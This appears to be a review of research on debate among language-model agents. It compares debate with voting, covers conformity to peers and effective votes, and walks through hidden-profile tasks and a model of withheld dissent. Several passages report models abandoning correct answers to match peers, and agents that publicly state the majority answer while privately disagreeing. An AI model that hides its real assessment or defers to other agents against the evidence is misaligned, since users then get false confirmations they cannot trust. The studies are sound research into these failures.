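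Kumarappan and Mujoo also provide evidence on whether training with human feedback makes models defer to peers. They compared chat models from four families with the base models they were built from. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base models gave in at least as often as the chat models. Chat training therefore cannot be the main source of this deference, at least when models must answer immediately, though it could still affect their responses in longer discussions.

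The same arguments were more effective when they appeared in the model's own earlier turns instead of a user's message. Llama gave in 97.75% of the time, up from 75.75%, and with deliberately weak arguments 93.0% of the time, up from 30.25%. This agrees with the label swap and shows that text presented as a model's own can lead it to a wrong answer even when the argument is weak.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted a "yes" or "no" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked the model another question about the same thing. In all 22 models tested, the inserted answer produced a similar pattern of internal activity whatever the topic. Removing this pattern eliminated at least 83% of the inserted answer's effect on the next answer.

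However, the pattern did not always make models repeat their answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a "yes" made a second "yes" more likely in only 19% of question pairs. Some of these reversals are sensible, because someone who considers chess a sport may be less likely to call it mainly a hobby. But in one Qwen model, the share rose from 12% to 81% when the prompt told it to act as an assistant instead of a survey respondent. The model seems to keep a record of its answer and use it differently depending partly on the next question and the prompt. In a debate, models answer the same question more than once, but Armstrong did not repeat questions, so the link to inertia is indirect.

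### What remains of an answer that a model gives up

Forcing a model to answer shows what it is about to say, but it may still be computing something that supports its old answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this with questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first identify the country as Spain. Ni and Zou had scripted peers all give the same wrong answer and checked whether the model's internal activity still pointed to the original intermediate fact.

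In three of four models, the original fact often still appeared in the model's activity even as the model gave the peers' answer. It was among the 100 words that the activity most strongly suggested more often than an unrelated fact was, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in Gemma-4-E4B. The difference was only 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but it rose to 25 when the experimenters hid Llama's earlier answer.

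Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a fact without believing it. Still, the fact can remain usable. When they pushed Qwen3.5-4B's internal activity toward the original fact, the model returned to its original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they pushed it toward an unrelated fact. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

In their first attempt, they told a model to report a particular letter regardless of its own answer, then looked for its own answer in its activity at that point. Their method did not rank that answer first in any of 1,000 cases, which shows a limit of reading answers directly. The forced-answer test may have a similar limit, since a model that is merely going along with its peers would produce the same letter as one they have persuaded.

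Hiding the earlier answer also changed how often models gave in:

| Model | Earlier answer visible | Earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

The first three models show the same kind of inertia that Kumaran and colleagues found with latitudes. Llama is an exception, so a visible earlier answer doesn't stop every model from being swayed by its peers.

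### When three agents count as one

The early shifts toward peers' answers affect the group's answers. Batra and colleagues compared debate with self-reflection on questions with a reference answer and fixed options. Debate raised the share of questions on which all three copies of the model agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma. The majority answer after debate was still slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers, by 1.2 points for Qwen, 0.5 for Llama and 1.2 for Gemma, although Llama's gain could be due to chance.

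These results are compatible because a group that would have been wrong by two votes to one can end up wrong by three to none. The group makes no additional error, but the user loses a dissenting vote that might have been a warning. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen groups ended up unanimous on that answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% after self-reflection. For Llama groups, the figures were 76% and 43%.

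To measure how much independent evidence three votes contain, Batra and colleagues used the formula

effective votes = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the copies' correctness. The group has three effective votes if the copies' mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0), and only one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the first answers differed, groups had 1.02–1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds of debate and 1.70–2.10 after as many rounds of self-reflection.

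The number of effective votes can be low even when debate helped. If one copy found a correct proof and convinced the other two, the group would have only one effective vote. The number is low here largely because 94–99% of the groups had become unanimous, compared with about 36% in self-reflection. Because it is low, a user should not count three matching answers after a debate as three separate confirmations. Agreement among the copies' first answers is better evidence of independent agreement, because each copy wrote its first answer before reading the others'.

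## Why copies of one model gain little from discussion

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues argue that discussion among copies of one model usually doesn't make each copy more likely to be right. They support this with a mathematical model of debate and tests on seven sets of questions. If they are right, discussion usually doesn't make up for the loss of independent votes.

### Beliefs that move in no particular direction

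The mathematical model represents a copy's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. In each round, a copy reads every answer in the group, including its own, and adds one to the count for each answer it reads. The researchers later used a more complex version of this model to study labels, which play no part here.

Suppose five copies each start with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five will answer correctly. A copy that adds these five answers to its counts then has 9 for the right answer and 6 for the wrong one, which is still 60% for the right answer.

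Single debates rarely follow the average so neatly:

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New counts | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 11 and 4 | 73.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 10 and 5 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 9 and 6 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 8 and 7 | 53.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 7 and 8 | 46.7% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 6 and 9 | 40.0% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the rises and falls cancel exactly. This holds for any starting counts. If the right answer has a of a copy's N counts and the copy reads n answers, the expected new belief is

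(a + n × a/N) / (N + n) = a/N

which is the old belief. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is one example. Another is Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with an extra ball of the same colour.

A copy's belief also becomes harder to change as its counts accumulate. After the first round, the belief can be anywhere from 40% to 73%, a range of 33 points. By the fifth round, the copy has so many counts that five new answers can make a difference of only 14 points. Beliefs therefore settle, near the truth in some debates and far from it in others.

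### What happens to the vote

The martingale result is about the average copy, but a debate usually returns the majority answer. In the example, each copy is right 60% of the time, and a vote on the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. The vote's accuracy approaches 100% as more copies are added, as long as the right answer is the most likely one. If each copy were right 40% of the time on a two-option question, a vote among five would be right 31.7% of the time.

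After one round of debate, all five copies have read the same answers and hold the same new belief. The table above implies that a second vote is right 67.5% of the time, slightly less often than the first. Each copy is as accurate as before, but the copies are now more often right or wrong together. If they ended up unanimous, as most of Batra and colleagues' groups did, and their average accuracy stayed at 60%, the vote would be right only 60% of the time.

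### Voting and debating on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five copies of one model on arithmetic, GSM8K, two parts of MMLU (professional medicine and formal logic), HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF, where the task is to pick the more helpful and less harmful of two texts. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
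| One copy | 72.05% | 62.03% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.77% | 69.29% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.12% | 67.88% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.50% | 67.61% |
| Vote without debate | 76.91% | 72.42% |

The vote without debate was also much cheaper. It needed five replies per question, while two rounds of debate needed 15, with longer prompts.

For Qwen, however, the vote's lead comes from one benchmark. On the 100 arithmetic questions, the vote was right 99% of the time and two-round debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. The Qwen results therefore show that debate added nothing on most tasks, but they don't show that voting is generally better. Llama's results favour voting more clearly, with the vote ahead on five of the seven benchmarks. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods scored within half a point of each other on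 GSM8K and HellaSwag.

Choi and colleagues report that the copies' average accuracy barely changed between rounds, as expected of a martingale. The arithmetic results don't fit this well. A single Qwen copy was right 81.4% of the time, but the group was right only 67% of the time after three rounds. Even if all five copies were right whenever the group was, and two of the five were right on every other question, their average accuracy would be only 80%, so the individual copies almost certainly got worse. Reading several pages of other copies' calculations may have disrupted their own, as seems to have happened to Ministral in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment.

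A flat average is also weak evidence that models count answers, because the average would stay flat if copies never changed their answers or if good and bad arguments persuaded them equally often.

### What the counts leave out

In the mathematical model, a careful proof and a bare guess each add one count. Suppose instead that right answers came with more convincing arguments, so that in the example each right answer added 1.5 counts and each wrong one added 1. One round would then raise the expected belief in the right answer from 60% to about 63%, and further rounds would keep raising it.

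Language models do respond to arguments, but this doesn't necessarily make their answers more accurate. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, peers' reasoning made copies more likely to correct a wrong answer and, to about the same extent, to give up a right one. The arguments acted like extra counts for both right and wrong answers, so a model of debate that ignores arguments can predict the average result quite well.

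The theorem also requires a copy's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies of one model meet this condition at the start because they have the same weights and prompt, but agents that differ in skill don't. If two agents have ten counts each, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 40%, then after both read both answers, the weaker agent's accuracy rises to 43% on average and the stronger one's falls to 77%. The average of the two remains 60%. Choi and colleagues extend their result to such groups with a measure of "collective intelligence" that also stays constant on average, so differences in skill alone don't make debate useful.

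Finally, the theorem assumes that a copy learns only from the answers it reads. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, point out that this leaves out any improvement a model makes by thinking again. Hao and colleagues found such improvement in their self-reflection control, in which copies read no peers' answers. So if accuracy rises during a debate, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed, but the peers' arguments did not necessarily cause the rise.

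### How one argument can outweigh a majority

Another mathematical analysis from the same year reaches the opposite conclusion. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, assume that each answer comes from a "latent concept", meaning a way of understanding the question. One concept is the true one and is the most likely to lead to the right answer. On reading its peers, a copy works out how likely each response would be under each concept and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

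new odds of a concept = old odds × (for each response, how much likelier it is under this concept than under the other)

The correct answer to "What is 60 divided by a half?" is 60 ÷ ½ = 120, but the common mistake is to halve 60 and answer 30. Suppose a copy of a model gives 120 a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Two peers answer 30 with vague explanations that are each twice as likely if the answer is 30 as if it is 120. A third explains that 60 contains 120 halves, an explanation that is nine times as likely if the answer is 120. The new odds are 2/3 × 9 / (2 × 2) = 1.5, so the copy now gives 120 a probability of 60%, although two of its three peers were wrong.

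Hu and colleagues prove two theorems about this process. According to the first, a copy is more likely to answer correctly after reading a set of responses in which at least one points to the true concept than after reading a set in which none does. The theorem requires the other responses in the two sets to be similar, because the result can't hold for every pair of sets. For example, if the third peer's explanation were only 1.1 times as likely under the right reading, the copy's belief in that reading would fall to about 15%. If all three peers gave weak explanations, each 1.1 times as likely under the wrong reading, the belief would fall only to 33%.

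The second theorem is that debate beats a vote on the first answers if at least one first response points to the true concept. Copies of one model often don't meet this condition. When Zhu and colleagues sampled five answers per question, all five were wrong on 21% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 26% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Both theorems also assume that the responses are independent given the concept. Hu and colleagues consider this reasonable when agents write in parallel. Writing in parallel stops copies from imitating one another in the first round, but they can still make the same mistake because they had the same training. If three copies give the same misleading argument, and it is twice as likely under the wrong reading, the formula counts that factor of two three times, which gives 8 to 1 evidence for the wrong reading. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), which uses the same kind of formula,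 warns that debate can entrench shared misconceptions when responses are correlated, though it can strengthen correct ideas when responses are diverse.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, seven copies of the same model debated for up to ten rounds. Debate was more accurate than a vote on the first answers in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, less accurate in six and equal in one. The average gain was only 0.3 percentage points, because Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.8 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 4.4 on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, gained on all six of its benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. Most of the individual differences are within the margin of error. On JudgeBench, where models judge other models' answers, the seven copies in most groups were either all right or all wrong after two rounds.

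The two analyses are compatible because they make different assumptions about what a copy learns from a response. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) treats them as descriptions of two situations. Debate neither helps nor hurts on average when all agents have the same beliefs and treat one another's responses equally, but it can correct mistakes when one response clearly points to the truth and the other agents can recognise this.

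### What a copy's agreement is worth

If a model's input identifies its peers as copies, the model should give their agreement less weight. Suppose a model and its peer are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions, and they give the same answer to one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so their agreement should raise the model's confidence from 70% to 84%.

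Now suppose that on half of all questions, the peer is guaranteed to give the same answer as the model, right or wrong. Agreement should then raise the model's confidence only to 75%. If the peer always gives the same answer, agreement should not raise the model's confidence at all.

A copy's disagreement, unlike its agreement, should count as much as that of an independent peer of the same skill. If the model and its copy give different answers, the question must be one on which they were not bound to agree, so the model's confidence in its answer should drop to 50%, as it would with the independent peer. But the model should not count several copies with the same objection as several objections. Four independent peers who reject the model's answer should leave it 93% sure that they are right. If the four always answer alike, they count as one peer, and the model should be undecided. Hao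 and colleagues' lone correct copies almost always gave up their answer after reading four peers' reasoning, which would be too often if the peers' mistakes were related.

Choi and colleagues describe adding counts as a Bayesian update. This is a good way to estimate how often the group gives each answer, but it makes little sense as a way for copies to find out which answer is right, because a peer's bare answer is just another random draw from probabilities that the copy reading it already has.

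Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) state in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that a message can improve the decision of a judge reading a debate only if it contains information about the answer that the judge doesn't already have. A copy's written reasoning can meet this condition, for instance by including a step that the reader had skipped. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems' decisions auditable, similarly argues that agreement among copies, or among models from different companies with overlapping training data, should carry little weight unless new, checked evidence comes with it.

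### Giving right answers more influence

If debate is neutral because right and wrong answers have equal influence, giving right answers more influence should improve accuracy. Choi and colleagues first tested this by checking answers against the answer key and preventing any copy that had answered correctly from changing its answer. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B rose to between 82% and 84%, compared with 76.91% for voting.

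No user could apply this rule in practice, and it exaggerates what better arguments could achieve because it also keeps lucky guesses. Someone guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in six attempts 82% of the time.

They then tried two rules that use the majority answer in place of the key:

- **Conformist:** a copy whose answer matches the majority in the previous round keeps it.
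- **Follower:** a copy adopts the previous majority answer with a probability of 30%, and otherwise answers again as usual.

Both rules raised the average for two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, and the best result for either was about 76.3%, still below the vote without debate. Under the conformist rule, this is because once three of the five copies agree, they keep their answer for the rest of the debate, whether it is right or wrong. Debate can therefore change the result only when no answer starts with three votes.

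Zhu and colleagues instead trained copies to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take their peers' confidence into account. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round if more confident answers are more often right and copies weight answers by confidence. This follows from the same arithmetic as the example in which right answers added 1.5 counts.

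More varied starting answers also increased the chance that at least one was right. The software sampled ten answers and began the debate with the five that differed most. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91%. Drawing ten answers instead of five must account for part of that increase.

With both changes, debate was more accurate than the vote on all six benchmarks for each model, by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. But debate also used more compute, because it ran for five rounds and the copies had extra training, partly on questions from the same benchmarks. The main comparison doesn't include a vote among the trained copies without debate, so the training itself may explain some of the gain.

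### Criticism addressed to one peer

In an ordinary debate, every copy reads the same answers, and no copy is assigned to check any particular one. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tries to change this with a method called TrueMAD. Before each revision, every copy writes advice to every other copy about that copy's reasoning. The adviser may defend a step, point out an error, fill a gap or ask a question. Each copy then revises its answer using the other copies' answers and the advice it received, which it is free to reject.

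They tested it with four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on AIME (90 competition math problems), GPQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Extra text might help regardless of its content, so they also ran two controls with the same number of additional model calls. In one, the copies received notes on the group's answers, but the notes were not addressed to any copy. In the other, each copy received three critiques it had written of its own answer. The table gives the average accuracy of individual copies after the last round.

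| | AIME | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, no debate | 23.1% | 52.8% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary debate | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| Debate with general notes | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| Debate with self-criticism | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Debate with advice from peers | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

Advice from peers did best on all three, by an average of 2.6 points over general notes and 3.2 over self-criticism. This is some of the better evidence that copies can learn from one another's reasoning. But the differences are small for the number of questions, since two points on AIME is about two problems, averaged over three runs. The first answers also differed between the conditions, so Bao and colleagues call the comparison supporting evidence rather than proof.

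Ordinary debate raised accuracy on AIME by almost seven points, a clear departure from a martingale. AIME answers depend on long calculations, so a copy may find a peer's error, or its own, by checking the working. But without a condition in which copies revise alone, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the peers.

Bao and colleagues also divided the chance that a wrong copy becomes right by the chance that a right copy becomes wrong. On AIME, this ratio was 0.85 in ordinary debate and 1.96 with advice. They treat a ratio below 1 as unfavourable, but the point at which accuracy stays constant is

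accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

At an accuracy of 30%, that is 0.43, because there are more than twice as many wrong copies that could be corrected as right copies that could switch to a wrong answer. Ordinary debate therefore already helped on AIME, and the advice helped more.

In TrueMAD, four copies write 12 pieces of advice before each of four revisions, which raises the number of model calls per debate from 20 to 68. The main experiments compare TrueMAD with other debates, but not with a vote among 68 independent answers. On each benchmark, the majority answer after the debate was slightly less accurate than the average copy, partly because Bao and colleagues counted ties as wrong.

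### Controlling who reads whom

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, try to prevent conformity by controlling which peers' responses each model receives. After every round, their software compares each pair of responses and measures how similar their conclusions are and how similar their explanations are. A small trained program uses these measurements to choose which responses to include in each model's next prompt. A second program sets how random each model's next reply will be. Both programs learn from whether the group's final answer is right.

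The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier debate methods with fewer tokens. Hiding some responses can protect a correct minority from a wrong majority, but the method doesn't check the reasoning itself. Its formula also lowers a model's uncertainty as its peers' responses become more like its own, whether the copies share an insight or a mistake. The trained programs may learn to allow for this, but only from patterns of agreement.

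Chen and colleagues check more of the content. Their debaters must support claims with quotations, which software compares with the original text, and must name possible weaknesses in their own arguments. A judge then decides. Checking quotations can expose invented evidence, though a debater can still draw a bad inference from an accurate quotation. They report better results than voting with the same number of tokens, but mainly when the two debaters are different models.

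### Debating only when a model is unsure

Yoa and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of discussion with voting at equal compute. In their method, one copy, the leader, answers alone. If the probabilities behind its answer suggest high confidence, the process stops. Otherwise, a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still low, a third agent offers support, and a fourth can act as an expert. The agents differ in their prompts and in how random their sampling is.

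On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash were:

| | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 |
| Three agents, two rounds of debate | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Vote among seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Leader with help when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Vote among five such leaders | 88.0% | 5,400 |

The vote among five leaders used nearly the same number of tokens as the ordinary vote and was right on eight more problems, a difference small enough to be luck. The evidence that a single leader saves tokens is stronger. It matched the accuracy of the vote among seven answers with about a fifth of the tokens. With GPT-4.1 mini, the leader was again about as accurate as the vote (74.2% to 73.8%) and used a quarter of the tokens.

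Yoa and colleagues also prove that their method improves on the leader's first answer. The proof assumes that seeing a correct peer makes the leader more accurate and that seeing only incorrect peers does no harm on average. Many of the models in the conformity experiments did not meet these two conditions. In practice, the method limits the risk of peers misleading the leader by showing it their answers only when its first answer is doubtful. In a check on 2,000 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, the most confident answers were right 85.5% of the time and the least confident 50.9%, so a leader that consults peers only when unsure puts fewer correct answers at risk.

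## Groups in which discussion improves the answers

Copies of one model usually gain little from discussion, but discussion has improved answers when the agents had different knowledge, either because they were models from different companies with different training or because an experimenter gave each agent facts that the others lacked. Even then, the answers often improved less than they could have.

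### Forecasts by three companies' models

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested groups of three models on 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. One question was whether new claims for unemployment benefit in the United States would exceed 220,000 in a particular week. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave a probability with reasons, read the other two forecasts and revised its own. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

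The score for each forecast was its log loss:

log loss = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower scores are better. A model that gives an event a probability of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score the most. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.69.

| | First forecasts | After reading peers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
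| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.017). This is only modest evidence, because Schneider and Schramm made four such comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests, and a common correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The copies gained nothing, and their slight losses could be due to chance.

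The gain is also small. It is equivalent to always giving the true outcome a probability of 61.8% (a score of 0.481) instead of 60.6% (0.501). The choice of model may matter far more. Before discussion, groups of Claude copies scored 0.437 and groups of Gemini copies scored 0.651 when they had the same information, though they answered different questions.

Schneider and Schramm wanted to find out whether models pool what they know. They had a model summarise human forecasters' comments on each question into three pieces of background information, and gave each agent either one piece or all three. But agents with all three pieces did not make clearly better first forecasts than agents with one, so agents with different pieces may have had little of value to share.

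Reading the other forecasts could also improve the median without any new argument. Suppose the three models' forecasts are 60%, 70% and 95%. The median is 70% and the average is 75%. If each forecast moves halfway toward the average, the median rises to 72.5%. Comparing the revised forecasts with a plain average of the first ones would show how much of the gain comes from moving toward the average.

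### Disks, papers and football matches

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found clearer gains with three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone. The three then discussed the question in a simulated chat room for up to ten rounds, with instructions to seek a consensus and keep most messages to about seven words. In most of the studies, each model then gave a final private answer, which could differ from the consensus.

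In the first study, the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from 14 photographs. The true numbers ranged from 38 to 589. The researchers measured error as the squared difference between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true number, so an estimate of half the true number has the same error as an estimate of twice the true number. The last column converts this error into a typical factor by which the estimates were too high or too low.

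| | Squared log error | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| One model before discussion | 0.230 | 3.0 |
| Average of the group's three first estimates | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Consensus | 0.164 | 2.5 |
| One model after discussion | 0.159 | 2.5 |

The consensus was more accurate than the average of the first estimates, but still poor. The models' private estimates stayed about as accurate as the consensus, so the benefit lasted beyond the discussion.

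In another condition, the models saw one another's first numbers and revised their own without talking. This also improved their answers, but less than discussion did. Discussion may have helped more because the models exchanged arguments or because they had more chances to revise. A discussion could last ten rounds, while the models that saw only numbers revised once.

Groups of three copies did not improve on the average of their first estimates, whichever model they used. The copies had the same photographs and time to talk as the diverse groups, so a second look at the jar can't by itself explain the diverse groups' success.

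In the second study, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The conference had rejected half and chosen the other half for oral presentation. The researchers compared the ratings with these decisions using the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Consensus ratings were again better than the average of the group's first ratings. In a smaller test on 20 papers, diverse groups improved, but groups of copies did not clearly improve. For 82 of the 100 papers, the private ratings after discussion matched the consensus, which would happen whether the models had been persuaded or had only conformed.

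The published p-values for the disks and papers make these results look more certain than they are. The calculations count every group as independent evidence, but up to 12 groups judged the same photograph and six judged the same paper.

The football study also compares discussion with averaging one event at a time, which avoids this problem. Before each round of the 2026 World Cup, the models forecast the winners of that round's groups or matches, covering 12 groups and 32 knockout matches in total. The average of the discussion groups' consensus forecasts was more accurate than the average of the independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016). The consensus average was also statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, even though the models had no information about the preceding year's football.

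Some of this gain may come from greater confidence rather than better judgement. The market's favourites won 35 of the 44 events. Someone who gave every favourite a 70% chance would have a Brier score of 0.172, and raising every forecast to 80% would improve the score to 0.163 without any more knowledge of the teams. Discussion could have improved the models' scores in the same way, by making them more confident in favourites.

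A study in which the models rated how suspicious another AI agent's behaviour was also favoured discussion.

In three of the four studies, the best model's first answers, averaged without discussion, were more accurate than the diverse groups' consensus. A user who knew which model was best for each task would therefore have done better using it alone in those studies. The best model varied, though. Gemini was best at disks and football but weakest at reviewing papers, where Claude was best.

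### What different models contribute

A diverse group could do better for at least three reasons. Its members' errors may cancel out, the discussion may give the best member more weight, or one model may offer an argument the others missed. Only the last requires models to learn from one another's reasoning.

If the benefit comes from errors cancelling out, a vote among the same models should capture it without any discussion. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested this with 80 teams of three different open-weight models, most of them small. It compared a three-round debate, which takes nine replies, with a vote among nine independent replies from the same models. On arithmetic, school mathematics, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%. The difference was nearly the same on a second set of problems. Teams of four models did about equally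 well with either method.

The models in these debates did correct one another. Diverse teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. This may be partly because a model often can't answer a question at all when most of its copies get it wrong, whereas a diverse team may include a stronger model that can. The corrections gave better results than a single answer, but extra votes gave slightly better results still.

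Many reported benefits of discussion disappear when the group is compared with several independent answers instead of one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group of agents beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the group was no longer ahead when compared with several independent answers.

Mixing models doesn't reliably beat the best single-model group either. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed groups of small models scored between the worst and the best single-model groups. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared teams of ten agents, five from each of two models, with single-model teams. The mixed team did worse than the better single-model team in six of eight cases. However, a mixed team of Llama and Ministral reached 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate, over 20 points more than a team of either model alone.

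One reason discussion beat averaging in the studies by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues may be that a bad estimate easily spoils an average, while a majority vote ignores a single wrong answer. Suppose a jar holds 300 disks and the models estimate 280, 100 and 90. Averaging the logarithms gives about 136. If the group settles on 200 because the first model argues well for its estimate, the consensus is much closer to 300 than the average is, although the discussion has produced no information that the first model didn't already have.

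This explanation also fits the copies' failure, since no copy is reliably better than the others. It fits the consensus rarely beating the best model, too. A direct test would be to count how often the consensus is more accurate than all three first answers. If it is closer to the truth and outside the range of those answers, the group can't have reached it by weighting them differently, so new arguments or a fresh look at the question must have contributed.

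### A fact for each agent

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents receive the same evidence, their messages can't add any information about the answer beyond that evidence. One agent can then help another only by pointing out something the other has overlooked. When agents hold different facts, even an agent that overlooks nothing can learn from the others.

Psychologists have studied group discussion in people since the 1980s with tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

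In one task, four agents play community leaders who must choose where to evacuate a village. All of them know the following:

- West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge.
- East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel.
- North Hill has a school that lacks privacy. A driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide has blocked the trails.

North Hill looks like the worst choice. But each agent also has one private fact:

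- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

None of these facts alone rules out a destination. The first two together mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the last two mean that the tunnel is blocked. The driveway to North Hill is therefore the only way out. The agents don't know that their information differs, so they have no obvious reason to mention a truck or ask about a dam.

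Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Before discussion, no model chose correctly more than 21.7% of the time. Discussion helped most models, and agents were then right 30.1% of the time on average. But they left much of the available information unused, since a single agent that received all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts.

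People also have difficulty pooling facts that are split among the members of a group. On three of the tasks, human participants were right 12.5% of the time before a 15-minute chat and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8% to 23.3% after discussion, and were right 73.3% of the time when they had all the facts. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), 65 studies of human groups found that the groups discussed shared facts substantially more than facts known to only one member.

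### Agents could use the facts but did not draw them out

A group can fail because nobody mentions the important facts or because the members misunderstand them. To find out which was happening, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in the first round. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them.

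Asking agents to share information was less effective. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 36.7% when the prompt included a note that agents might have different information, and 46.7% when it included an instruction to share everything they knew. The standard prompt also called for messages of only one or two sentences, which may have led agents to leave out facts that seemed unimportant.

More discussion did not solve the problem either. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these tasks was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. Larger groups tended to gain less from discussion. Groups of three agents improved by 34.8 percentage points, and groups of seven by 0.6. But the comparison covers only a few tasks, and a larger group also has more private facts to collect.

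Wan and colleagues found that decisive facts disappear as agents rewrite their positions. In HiddenBench, many such facts never come up, so an agent that repeats its first answer may have heard no reason to change it.

### When agents hide their disagreement

An agent may also have a reason to disagree but go along with the others in public. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, looked for this by asking agents the same question twice in each round, once for the group to read and once privately. They then built a mathematical model of discussion from three quantities:

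- c, the withholding rate, is how often an agent that privately disagreed with the visible majority now states the majority's answer.
- a, the internalization rate, is how often such an agent also adopts that answer privately.
- γ, the net correction rate, is how much more often agents facing disagreement move from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Suppose only a few agents have the right answer. Each round, open disagreement increases their number at a rate of (1 − c) × γ, and internalization reduces it at a rate of c × a. The correct minority therefore grows only if c is below

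c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is about 55%. If a falls to 0.2, the threshold rises to 75%, because agents that only pretend to agree can still speak up later.

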